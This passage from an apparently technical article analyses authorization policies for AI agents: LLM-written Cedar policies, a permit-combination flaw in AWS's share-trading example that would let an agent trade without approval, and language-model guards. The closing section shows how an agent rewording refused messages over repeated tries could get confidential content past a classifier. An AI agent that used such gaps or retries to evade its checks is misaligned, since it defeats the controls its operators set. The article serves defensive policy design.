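The last two rows use requests derived from requirements documents for healthcare, education and conference management. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all requests that each method could both express and decide correctly, about 35% for direct drafting and 85% for AutoCedar. Formal checks help a great deal, but in 22 of the 200 cases, AutoCedar's policy still gave a different answer from the reference policy on at least one request.

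These remaining errors probably come more from the target than from the policy. On a separate benchmark of 221 tasks that supply the formal target, AutoCedar produced a policy that met the target every time. The hard part is apparently stating precisely what a policy should do, and a model can write the policy once somebody has done that.

### Valid policies with the wrong meaning

Automatic checks can find policies that contradict each other or never apply. If a model writes `amount > 500 && amount <= 50`, the analyser reports that the policy denies everything. The checks cannot detect a policy that accurately expresses the wrong intention. AWS's refund limit compares the amount with 2500, and AWS warns that the document and the tool must use the same units. If the tool counts in cents, the policy blocks every refund above $25. No general check would flag that policy, because it is valid,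 consistent and often applies.

Experts make such mistakes too. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that trades shares for a private bank. Among other things, the bank requires a recent market price before each trade and an advisor's approval for any trade over $25,000. As printed, each requirement is a separate `permit`:

| Policy for `execute_trade` | Permits the trade if |
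|---|---|
| Recent price | The agent looked up a price in the last 30 seconds |
| Approval | The trade is under $25,000 or has an unused approval |
| Advisor present | The advisor has *not* interacted in the last 15 minutes |

AgentCore, like Cedar, needs only one matching `permit` to allow a call, although AWS describes the process as if every policy had to permit it. If a bank installed these policies together, an agent could therefore look up a price and then make a trade of any size without approval.

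An analyser could find this problem even without understanding the history. Let p mean that the price is recent and q that the trade has an approval, and treat both as unknowns. Let x be the value of the trade. Ignoring the other policies, the bank's requirement fails if

(p ∨ x < 25,000 ∨ q) ∧ x > 25,000 ∧ ¬q

has a solution, and it does, for example with p true, q false and x = 30,000. The solver can find it only because somebody has written the requirement as a separate formula. None of the five standard analyses would reveal the error if the author supplied nothing but the policies.

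The advisor policy has another fault. It is supposed to stop the agent from trading once the advisor has been away for 15 minutes, but its condition begins with `unless` instead of `when`, so it permits trades only once the advisor has been away that long. Checking the policy against AWS's own table of expected results would expose the error. In the table, a trade succeeds 3 minutes after the last interaction and fails after 20, but the printed policy by itself does the opposite in both cases. A few sample requests with expected answers are therefore a good supplement to formal analysis, as they are for people who read temporal logic.

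AWS's authoring tool avoids the problem with separate permits by turning most limits into `forbid` policies, which no `permit` can override. This is usually the better choice, but a `forbid` that causes an error has no effect, so its author has to rule out overflow and missing fields.

### Guards decided by a language model

Some conditions depend on what a text means. Dogwood policies can call Amazon's Guardrails, a set of content checks. In AWS's example, the policy blocks the filing of a dispute if the check finds a Social Security number in the description with a confidence of at least 0.2. Other systems ask a language model a question such as "Is this message confidential?"

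An analysis can treat the model's output as another unknown, since no solver can predict it. Suppose a policy allows an email if the recipient works for the company or the model classifies the message as not confidential. If i means that the recipient works for the company and c means that the model classifies the message as confidential, the policy is i ∨ ¬c.

| Claim | Can a solver prove it? |
|---|---|
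| Internal messages always go through | Yes, because i ∨ ¬c is true whenever i is |
| An external message never goes out after the model answers "yes" | Yes, because i is false and c is true |
| No confidential message goes to an outsider | No, because c is the model's answer, which may be wrong |
| A refused message cannot get through in different words | No, because the model may answer differently for the new text |

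An analysis can also treat a check's result as an unknown number instead of an unknown answer. If s is the confidence score, then s ≥ 0.8 implies s ≥ 0.2, so a policy that refuses filings with s ≥ 0.2 is at least as strict as one that refuses filings with s ≥ 0.8. This holds however inaccurate the check is, as long as both policies receive the same score.

The proviso can fail if a model returns different answers to the same question. Suppose one policy allows a message to leave the company if the model classifies it as not confidential, and another allows it to go to a human reviewer if the model classifies it as confidential. If both policies use one stored answer, every message has an allowed destination. If each policy calls the model separately, the first answer may be "confidential" and the second "not confidential", and then neither policy allows the message to go anywhere. An analysis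 needs a separate unknown for each call to the model, because a single unknown for both answers would miss this case.

Repeated attempts are a more serious problem, because an agent can rewrite a refused message and try again. If the model misses 5% of confidential messages and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 20 versions has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one through. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but an attacker who steers the agent can also search for wordings that the model misses. A rule that blocks all external messages after the first refusal would reduce that probability to 5%. A solver could verify that the policy enforces this rule, because the rule depends only on the model's output. However, one false alarm would block all external messages for the rest of the session.
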